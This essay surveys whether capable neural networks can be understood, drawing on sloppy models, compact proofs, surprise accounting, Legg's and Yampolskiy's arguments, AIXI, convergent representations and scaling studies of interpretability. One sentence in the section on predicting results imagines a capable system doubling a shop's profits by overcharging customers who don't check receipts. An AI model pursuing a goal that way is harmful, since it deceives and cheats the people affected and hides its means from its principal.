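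Epiplexity is the only one of these that researchers can estimate for the kind of data that language models learn from, but it doesn't measure conceptual complexity either. A network that reads each town's founding year many times will learn it, and its loss will fall as it does. If each founding year takes 9 bits, a million towns add about 9 million bits to the estimate, but they don't make the network any harder to explain. Logical depth has the opposite problem. "It tries every continuation" is a short and complete explanation of the perfect chess program, but it doesn't help anyone see why a particular move is good.

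### When only a few combinations matter

A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads because water molecules keep knocking its particles about. The details of these collisions depend on the shape of the molecules, but you can predict the spread from one number, the diffusion constant, without knowing those details.

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) studies why so many details drop out. Its simplest example has particles on a line that at each step stay put or jump up to three places left or right. The model's seven parameters are the probabilities of these moves. After one step, the particles' positions reveal all seven. After many steps, the positions depend mostly on three combinations of the parameters, which determine whether the number of particles grows, how fast the particles drift and how widely they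 spread.

The researchers calculated the importance of each independent combination of parameters from the Fisher information matrix, a table of how much small changes in the parameters change the model's predictions. They call a combination stiff if changing it alters the predictions a lot and sloppy if it makes little difference. In models of radioactive decay, signalling inside cells and magnetism, and in a neural network, importance fell by a roughly constant factor from each combination to the next, often by ten orders of magnitude or more in total. A combination ten orders of magnitude below the stiffest takes 10¹⁰ times as much data to measure and affects the predictions 100,000 times less.

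A short theory can therefore describe a model with many parameters. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) suggests that this is why people can understand the world at all. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Transtrum and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways to find a model with fewer parameters that explains the data equally well.

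However, the short theory is enough to answer only some questions. Machta and colleagues found that all seven parameters of the particle model mattered equally after a single step, so there were no stiff or sloppy combinations. These appeared only when they measured the system in less detail, either by letting more time pass or, in the model of magnetism, by observing fewer of the atoms. A language model's average loss on ordinary text is like the spread of the ink, and its answer to a question about one small town is like the position of the particles after one step. There could therefore be a short theory of a network's overall performance but no short theory that covers every fact it has learned.

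A stiff combination of parameters may also mean nothing to a person. Physicists were familiar with drift and diffusion long before anyone calculated a Fisher information matrix, but a combination of a billion weights might predict a network's behaviour very well without matching any concept that people have a name for.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

Researchers can also measure how good a proposed explanation of a network is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns the explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. If the explanation captures how the network works, the proof should be short, and the accuracy it guarantees should be close to the network's actual accuracy.

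They tried this on 151 small transformers, each trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. By the dimensions they give, each network has about 8,300 parameters. The explanation is simple. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies the number with the most weight to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4.

The network has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. One way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all of them, which requires no understanding. The researchers compared this with 101 other proof strategies that use more or less of the explanation. The table gives the results for three of the 102 strategies, with proof length measured in arithmetic operations.

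| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network's insides | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

A little understanding made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using the whole explanation made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the guarantee by another 25 points, because the explanation is only approximately true. The attention head's weights depend mostly on the size of the numbers, but also slightly on other things. These small errors hardly affect the network's actual accuracy, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. In one attempt, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

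Networks that matched the explanation more closely got higher guarantees from proofs of the same length, which suggests that the method measures how accurate an explanation is. But the relation was loose, accounting for only 41% of the variation even for the type of proof where it was clearest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) favours compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together. But Gross and colleagues already had the explanation when they began, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. They also suspect that there is often no short, human-understandable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, proofs for large networks will be long even when the explanation is good.

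### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes explanations that assume there is no hidden structure unless somebody points some out. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but it is a sensible guess unless somebody finds a pattern. Like that guess, ARC's explanations could be wrong. When ARC tried this approach on the network that finds the largest of four numbers, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

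To grade such an explanation, ARC counts how much surprise it leaves:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

ARC measures two quantities in bits. The first counts the coincidences identified in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once you know about them.

Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. If you knew nothing about the circuit, each output would be equally likely to be true or false, so the total surprise would be 256 bits.

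Next, you notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes 1 bit to specify, since the gate could have been an AND gate. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits, so the total falls to 107.25. You then see a pattern in how the NOT gates in the top and bottom halves of the circuit match up. This takes 15 more bits to specify and makes "true" slightly more likely, which lowers the total only to 107.17.

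Finally, you notice that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes 7 more bits and completes the explanation. The bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true. The total is now 23 bits, all of them for the explanation. ARC built the circuit by copying and negating a random top half, so ARC has no reason to expect a better explanation.

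The 15-bit step hardly lowered the total, but the full explanation depends on it. A researcher who accepted only discoveries that immediately lowered the total by much might give up at 107 bits.

Surprise accounting also gives a reasonable answer for memorised facts. A lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation leaves less total surprise, which is probably the case for the founding years of towns.

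ARC has no working method for large networks yet. It plans to have a computer search for the explanation with the least surprise while the network trains. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, the team has since moved to simpler networks with random weights. It conjectures that if you can estimate a quantity by running a network on random inputs, you can estimate it at least as well from the network's structure. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's new executive director calls its programme "an ambitious bet".

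A total in bits still wouldn't measure how hard an explanation is for a person to understand. The 23-bit explanation is easy for someone who knows that "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B", but would baffle anyone else.

### Subjects with no short theory

All of these methods assume that a short explanation is worth looking for. Sean Linehan disagrees in an essay quoted in Conffab's *Billion-Parameter Theories*. He thinks a trained network can itself be the theory of a complex system, and that the theory of a particular economy or climate "will always be vast". If a language model's subject is everything people write about, a faithful account of what the model has learned might then be nearly as large as the model.

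This could well be true. Most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and an economy may not be an exception. But failing to find a short theory is only weak evidence that none exists, and Chaitin's theorem makes it very unlikely that anyone could prove that none does. For well over a thousand years, astronomers predicted the planets' positions with circles that moved on other circles, and added more circles when the predictions were off. Kepler then replaced each planet's set of circles with one ellipse, whose size and shape can be described with two numbers.

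Linehan thinks the smallest design that can learn any complex system might be compact and universal, even if what it learns is not. But a short description of that design can leave out most of what we want to know. For example, Nanda and colleagues knew exactly how they had built and trained their network, but they still had to study its weights to find out that it was using trigonometry.

A long theory also isn't necessarily hard to understand. A national railway timetable has many thousands of entries and no formula that generates them, yet any passenger can use it because planning a trip takes only a few entries. An economy may be much harder to explain, even with a theory of the same length. The price of bread depends on wages, rents and the price of wheat, each of which depends on many other prices, so fully explaining it could require most of the theory.

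## Must a more capable system be harder to understand?

Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable system must be beyond human understanding, however it is explained. Parts of their case are mathematical proofs, so their case depends on whether those proofs apply to systems people might build.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a simple program could be a very powerful predictor. He imagined a program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each next digit. The program has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. It can take as much time and see as many digits as it needs.

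Legg showed that every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. To construct one, ask the predictor for its first guess and write down the opposite. Then show it that digit, ask for the next guess, write down the opposite again, and so on. The predictor gets every digit wrong. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it) is at most slightly greater than the predictor's. A predictor *p* that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore satisfy

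*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *p*. To learn every sequence with up to a million bits of complexity, a predictor needs about a million bits of its own.

He then proved that once *n* is large enough, no formal system can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to *n* bits. If one could, a short program could search all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the predictor. The program would only have to contain the rules of the formal system and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. The predictor it printed would therefore be far simpler than *n* bits, which contradicts the first result. Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, about twice the length of the one-line program that prints the addition table.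 He concludes that beyond this limit, researchers will have to develop general predictors mainly by experiment.

These proofs are sound, but they cover only predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, and Legg shows that nobody could ever compute the difficult sequences. He describes one short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose first *n* digits, from some *n* onwards, take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. At 100 digits, that allows about 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. A short program can therefore learn to predict anything likely to come up in practice.

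But it is too slow to use. To predict the digit after the first 100, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. A system that has to answer within seconds can't search like this, so it has to store much of what it has learned. This supports a weaker but more believable claim, that a *fast* predictor of a varied world probably needs a long description.

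Even so, a long description isn't necessarily hard to understand. A list of the founding years of a million towns is long but simple to read. Predicting something also doesn't always require a full description of it. Legg gives the example of a sequence that starts with a long random string and continues with zeros forever. The sequence can be as complex as you like, but a program that always guesses zero learns it, because it makes no mistakes once the random string ends. Legg's limit of 1,000 bits also doesn't distinguish a model with a billion parameters from one with a trillion, since both are almost certainly far past it. People can still test a predictor even if nobody can prove how powerful it is.

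### AIXI

In theory, an extremely capable agent can have a very short description. Marcus Hutter defined one, now known as AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At each step *k*, the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It chooses its next action by the rule

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) Σ 2^(−length of *q*).

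The last sum runs over every program *q* that would have produced everything the agent has seen so far, given its actions. Each program is a possible explanation of the world, and shorter ones get more weight, so that a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The alternating maxima and sums find the best plan up to the final step *m* by choosing the best action at each step and averaging over what might happen next.

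No computer can run AIXI, because that would require determining the output of every program, including those that run forever without producing anything. Hutter's computable version uses only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps, but it still needs about *t* × 2ˡ steps per action, or about 10³⁰¹ × *t* when *l* = 1,000. The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave very badly.

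Legg's theorem covers only predictors that a computer can run, so it doesn't apply to AIXI. AIXI shows that great capability doesn't by itself imply a long description. But you could memorize its formula and still not understand what it does. Suppose AIXI ran a power station for a year and then closed a valve. From the formula, you would know that closing the valve had the highest expected reward, averaged over all programs that fit the year's data. An engineer would want to know, for example, that the pressure in the second boiler was rising. A system's learning rule can be very short even if what it has learned is not. This is also true of a language model, whose training procedure fits on a page.

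### Must a simple explanation be wrong?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people won't be able to understand some decisions of advanced AI, even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both comprehensible and 100% accurate, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of it. He accepts that people can understand simple programs, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, and is mainly concerned with a superintelligence that acts in new and unrestricted settings.

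His example is a network that decides mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every weight is just a copy of the network. An explanation that names the two most important facts is easy to follow, but he considers it inaccurate because the other 98 contributed too.

However, two facts can sometimes explain a single decision with complete accuracy. If the network rejects everyone who is both bankrupt and unemployed, whatever the other 98 facts are, those two facts explain why it rejected a bankrupt, unemployed applicant. Whether most decisions have such short explanations depends on the network.

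Yampolskiy also argues from compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full record of the model and its data, but no method can shorten every possible record without losing information, because there are 2ᴺ strings of *N* bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. This proves that some strings can't be shortened, but it doesn't prove that an AI system's decisions are among them. Most strings of letters can't be shortened much, but any English novel can, because its letters aren't random.

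A third argument uses Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof. Yampolskiy matches decisions with statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But a system reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, and a list of those steps proves that it would decide that way. The claim that the decision was *right* may still have no proof. Yampolskiy himself says that the match between decisions and statements doesn't preserve their meaning.

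Yampolskiy's argument from human limits is less formal and harder to dismiss. An adult who explains to a five-year-old where babies come from has to leave out nearly everything. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be at least as large, and thinks people couldn't grasp an idea that required an IQ above 250. But adults have advantages over the child, such as years to study, written notes and colleagues to share the work. Yampolskiy also grants that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it. Similarly, a chess player can follow a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in 12 moves once someone shows her the moves, even if she would never have found it herself. Still, an explanation might have far too many steps, or need ideas that nobody can hold in mind. The argument makes it plausible that some explanations are beyond human understanding,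 but it doesn't show that each gain in capability makes a system harder to explain.

A theorem from algorithmic information theory puts the conflict between simplicity and accuracy more precisely. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats both a model *f* and its explanation *g* as functions that turn inputs into outputs. If

*K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*

for a suitable constant *c*, there is at least one input on which *f* and *g* disagree. The proof takes one step. If they agreed on every input, the short program for *g* would also be a program for *f*, so *f* couldn't be so much more complex.

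A mismatch on one input may matter very little. The rule for addition is much simpler than the clerk's faulty copy of the addition table, so the theorem correctly implies that the rule doesn't match the copy everywhere. But they differ only where the clerk made random mistakes, and there is nothing to understand about those.

The theorem also compares the explanation with the complexity of the model's behaviour, which can be far less than the size of its weights. The transformer that adds modulo 113, for example, behaves almost exactly like a one-line program.

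Rao then claims that no regulation can require unrestricted capability, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. This theorem alone can't support the claim, because one wrong answer in a trillion would be negligible by most standards. In practice, it matters whether the errors fall on important cases, which depends on the particular model and explanation.

### Finding the explanation

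Even if a short explanation exists, it may take too long to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this for multi-layer perceptrons, the type of network that makes up the feed-forward part of a transformer. One problem it covers is finding a small sufficient circuit, a set of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input after you remove all the other neurons.

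Trying every set soon becomes impossible. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, and one with 10,000 has about 2.7 × 10³³. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means you can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Finding a circuit that matches the network on *all* inputs is harder still. Keeping the network shallow or the circuit small doesn't remove the difficulty in general, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

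However, these results describe the worst case, and some slightly easier problems have fast solutions. One is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but may contain superfluous ones. To find one, you can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The set you had just before the change is sufficient, and the last neuron you removed is essential to it. This takes at most one test per neuron, so a network with ten times as many neurons needs only about ten times as many tests.

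Adolfi and colleagues think that a widely used circuit discovery method, which removes components in much this way, gives interesting results because it solves the easier problem. They also suggest translating the single-input problem into a type of logic puzzle that existing software often solves well, even though that type is also NP-complete. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

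Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier than in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but say the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that fail on new inputs. That is a serious practical warning, especially for large networks, but it concerns how much computing it takes to find an explanation. A circuit that took a year of computing to find may still be easy to understand.

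### Perfect chess without a reason

Chess endgame tables are probably the best example of a highly capable system that people can't follow. A table lists every position with a given set of pieces, along with the result if both sides play perfectly. A program builds it backwards, starting by marking every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. It then marks a position as a win if any move leads to a position marked as a loss, and as a loss if every move leads to a position marked as a win. The program repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. There are about 424 trillion positions with seven pieces, and a common set of tables for up to seven pieces takes about 18 terabytes.

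In chess, a forced win with king, rook and knight against king and two knights can take more than 240 moves. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would understand these moves no better than a beginner. He wrote of playing through them, "It's like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian." Nobody can give a short explanation of why the winning moves work, even though anyone can understand how the table was produced and check that each move is correct.

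But the same procedure gives a table for king and pawn against king, which has fewer than 200,000 positions. People play this ending perfectly with a few rules about which squares the king has to reach and whose move it is when the kings face each other. Both tables give perfect play, so the table for the longer ending is harder to understand because of the ending itself, not because the table is more capable. A compact theory of the longer ending may still exist, and a player who only wants to win most of the time may need much less than the table.

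### Predicting the result but not the moves

Someone who plays through the 240-move win can't guess the next move but knows who will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that authors can't realistically portray characters much cleverer than themselves. If you could predict every move of a much stronger player, you could play equally well by making those moves yourself. So you must be unsure of some moves, although you can be confident of the result.

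The Elo rating system for chess players expresses this confidence as a number. If a player is rated *D* points above her opponent, her expected score (with a draw as half a point) is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91 per game, and one with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 0.99. As the gap widens, a weak player watching the game becomes surer of the result but is usually worse at guessing the moves.

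Greater capability can even make a system's individual actions easier to predict when people already know the right answer. A pupil who gets 99% of her sums right is more predictable than one who gets 70% right, because the second pupil makes more mistakes, and a mistake could be almost anything.

To predict a result this way, you have to know what the system is trying to achieve. In chess the rules define the goal, but an AI system's goal may be what people want to find out. Predicting the result may also miss what matters most. A shop owner who asks a very capable system to double her profits could correctly predict that they will double without knowing that the system will do it by overcharging customers who don't check their receipts.

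### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, set out a common objection to mechanistic interpretability that is based on size rather than capability. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or one paragraph. If this billionfold reduction were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They also warn that compressing an explanation loses rare cases, where risks often arise.

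They compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. Similarly, they recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can strengthen or weaken to make a model more honest, for example. They propose understanding models at this higher level and don't claim that large models are impossible to understand.

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, had already set a different standard. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes his hope of turning a network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines, but such code can be useful to people who never read all of it.

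Hendrycks and Hiscott also say researchers merely assume that AI systems reason by processes people can grasp. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of that assumption, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. AI systems find patterns in DNA and protein sequences that scientists often can't make sense of, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says recent papers show that interpretability can help. Part of the dispute is over what an explanation is for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want philosophers to help the field clarify such concepts.

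A network's file size can overstate how hard it is to understand. The transformer that adds modulo 113 is far larger than its task requires, and other networks may be too. A language model almost certainly can't be explained in one paragraph, but much of its size may come from stored facts rather than ideas.

The objection about rare cases is stronger. Someone who wants to know whether a model would ever help to poison a water supply can't rely on an explanation that is right 99.9% of the time. She has to know which lines to read for that question, but she doesn't need to read the tens of millions of others.

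### Olah's curve

Olah also expects some gains in capability to make networks easier to understand. According to evhub, who stresses that the account is his own interpretation, Olah expects very simple models, such as weighted sums with a few terms, to be easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. With more capacity, models form clearer concepts and become easier to interpret, until about human level. Beyond that, Olah expects them to become harder to interpret again as they adopt concepts that are just as clear but alien to people.

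His evidence was that he found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less accurate one from 2012. The comparison supports the idea that more capable networks can have clearer concepts, but it isn't evidence that larger ones do, because InceptionV1 has only about a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet.

Two image classifiers are far too little evidence for a curve with two falls and a rise. Nobody has agreed on units for either axis, and the final fall is a guess about systems that didn't exist when Olah drew it. evhub suspects the final fall would only reflect the limits of an unaided human, and that people with AI assistants might keep the curve level or rising. That would depend on whether they could trust the assistants' explanations.

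### Do minds converge on the same concepts?

If capable systems end up with the same concepts as people, the final drop in interpretability that Olah describes might come late or not at all. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters far from the system, that people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. For example, the air in a tyre contains an astronomical number of molecules, but a driver, a mechanic and a pressure sensor all need only the pressure.

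Wentworth and David Lorell have made part of this precise. Suppose two people each flip the same bent coin a thousand times, with results *X*₁ and *X*₂. The coin's bias Λ has two properties:

- Once you know Λ, one person's flips tell you nothing more about the other's: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- You can work out Λ, to a good approximation, from either person's flips alone.

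They call a variable with both properties a natural latent. If two agents make the same predictions about the flips and each explains them with a natural latent, each agent's variable approximately determines the other's, so the agents can translate between the two variables.

The theorem doesn't show that trained networks use natural latents, or that such variables exist for every subject. It also requires the two agents to make the same predictions, and a superintelligence would presumably make better ones than people do. Even if every capable mind eventually arrived at the concept of an electron, this wouldn't have helped Aristotle understand a mind that got there first. Convergence would mean that people could in principle learn a new concept, but they might still have to catch up. Most of the evidence on whether people can learn such concepts from machines comes from games.

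Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's internal activity and counted how many the two models shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest average agreement was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas chance would give about 0.01 for a thousand items. They left open whether 0.16 is a strong match hidden by noise or a weak one.

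Two papers from 2026 weaken this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that some measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, measures that compare whole sets of representations lost most of the convergence, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained. *Back into Plato's Cave* compared models on far larger collections of items and found much less agreement. Among a thousand pictures, a spaniel's nearest neighbours may be the other dogs, but among millions they should be very similar spaniels. Two models can agree on broad categories and still disagree on such details.

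Even if two networks produce the same output, one can be much easier to understand than the other. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained networks of the same design in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. In the bred network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight usually just distorted the picture. The two networks were the same size and drew practically the same skull, so the difference must have come from how each one developed.

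## Are larger networks harder to take apart?

To study the effect of size, researchers have to compare networks of different sizes that developers trained in the ordinary way, because the skull networks provide no evidence about it.

Researchers also have to decide what "harder" means. The difficulty of explaining a network depends on the number of parts, how clear each part is, and coverage, which is how much of the network's behaviour the explained parts account for. A network with ten times as many equally clear parts takes ten times as long to explain, but explaining it doesn't require more skill.

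The number of parts grows with size, though often more slowly than the parameter count. One such part is the neuron, a single number in the stretched vector of a transformer's feed-forward network. A layer of width *d* has 4*d* neurons and about 12*d*² parameters, or about 3*d* parameters per neuron, so wider networks have more parameters per neuron. GPT-3 has nearly 120 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only about 15 times as many neurons (about 4.7 million, compared with 307,200).

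Nobody can calculate clarity or coverage from a network's dimensions, so researchers have to measure them.

### Asking people what a unit responds to

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used human judges to measure how clear individual units were to people in nine image classifiers. A unit here is a neuron or similar small component whose activity rises when a picture contains certain things, such as dogs' snouts or diagonal stripes. The classifiers ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and the researchers picked 84 units at random from each.

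A participant saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new pictures activated it more. For example, someone who noticed that the strongly activating pictures all showed snouts would choose the new picture with a snout. Guessing would be right half the time.

More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, about 76,000 of which passed the quality checks. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Training on 400 million pictures instead of one million made no practical difference. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, which Olah had found easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. These results therefore give no evidence that models kept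 getting easier to interpret as they became more capable after 2014.

Zimmermann and colleagues had reasons to expect an improvement. A larger network has room to give each feature its own unit instead of storing features in superposition, and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. But the scores did not improve with network size or training data. The largest network was only 13 times the size of the smallest, so the result may not hold over several orders of magnitude. A vision model with 22 billion parameters already existed, but its developers hadn't released the weights.

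The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the test used the two pictures that activated each unit most and least in the whole collection. Scores fell sharply when the researchers repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme pictures. A unit that responds most to snouts may also respond moderately to fur, mud and leather sofas, which people can't learn from nine pictures of snouts.

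Another version of the test replaced the photographs with artificial pictures that an algorithm had adjusted until they strongly activated a unit. People did worse with these, and their scores tended to be lower for the more accurate classifiers. But researchers had developed the algorithm mainly on GoogLeNet, so it may simply work less well on newer designs.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that having human judges test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons would cost about $17 million. A follow-up paper, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a score for vision models that needs no human judges.

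### Explanations written by GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had already tried to automate the work for language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with one neuron's activity at each token, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A language model then had to predict the neuron's activity on a passage from the explanation alone. The score was mainly the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

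They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI says in its summary that the method does poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. In their seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write that the scores "plummet" as the explained model grows.

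This may mean that the parts of larger models are less clear, or only that neurons are the wrong parts to look at. If several features share one neuron, no short explanation can fit that neuron, even if each feature is simple. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that would be easy to explain. Those directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in the same layer, according to Atkinson and Feucht.

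That is a big improvement, but the search selected for high scores, so it would pick out easily explained directions even if they had little to do with how the model works. The result shows that the layer contains clearer parts, but not that those parts account for much of what the layer does.

A high score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations by changing a neuron's activity. For example, suppose a neuron is said to represent years. While the model completes "The year after 1990 is", a researcher can replace the neuron's activity with the activity it shows for 1850. If the explanation is right and the model relies on that neuron, the answer should change. The study found that the explanations of even the best-scoring neurons were far from faithful.

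### Heatmaps on pets and X-rays

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested explanations of single decisions by 11 image classifiers with 7 million to 303 million parameters. They used five methods that produce heatmaps, which mark the areas of a picture that most affected a decision. They checked whether the marked areas fell within an outline of the relevant part of the picture, such as the animal in a pet photo or the infected area in a chest X-ray.

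One of their two scores works as follows. If the outline contains *K* pixels, take the *K* pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and calculate the share inside the outline:

score = (top *K* pixels inside the outline) ÷ *K*.

In 90 statistical tests for differences between models of the same family, the largest model scored best in 11, smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were very small.

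The study is good evidence that these heatmaps don't improve reliably with size. But most of the scores were so low that we can't tell much from them about whether larger models are less clear. A random heatmap's score should roughly equal the share of the picture inside the outline, and many of the real heatmaps scored barely higher.

| Pictures | Share of picture inside the outline | Range of average scores |
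|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 19.5% to 37.7% |
| Pets | 29.7% | 29.3% to 45.8% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.9% to 3.3% |

A heatmap can also score low because the model relied on the wrong part of the image. On the collapsed-lung X-rays, the models ranked a patient with the condition above one without it 77% to 87% of the time, yet the heatmaps almost entirely missed the areas the experts had outlined. If a model relied on a tube that doctors had inserted to treat the lung, for example, an accurate heatmap would mark the tube and get a low score. That score would be a useful warning about the model, but it wouldn't mean the model was hard to understand.

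### Splitting a model into millions of features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find better parts than neurons. Researchers had tried them mainly on small language models until 2024, when two groups used them on much larger ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three split up the activity at a layer halfway through the model. Training minimised

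loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (total feature activity),

averaged over tokens. A higher λ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate.

Many of the features were easy to name. One in the largest autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. One in the smallest responded to all kinds of transport links, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues took four features and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 pieces of text matched the label of each. Whenever a feature was strongly active, the text matched very well. Weaker activity was less specific. The bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers had chosen the four features for their straightforward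 meaning, so they weren't a representative sample.

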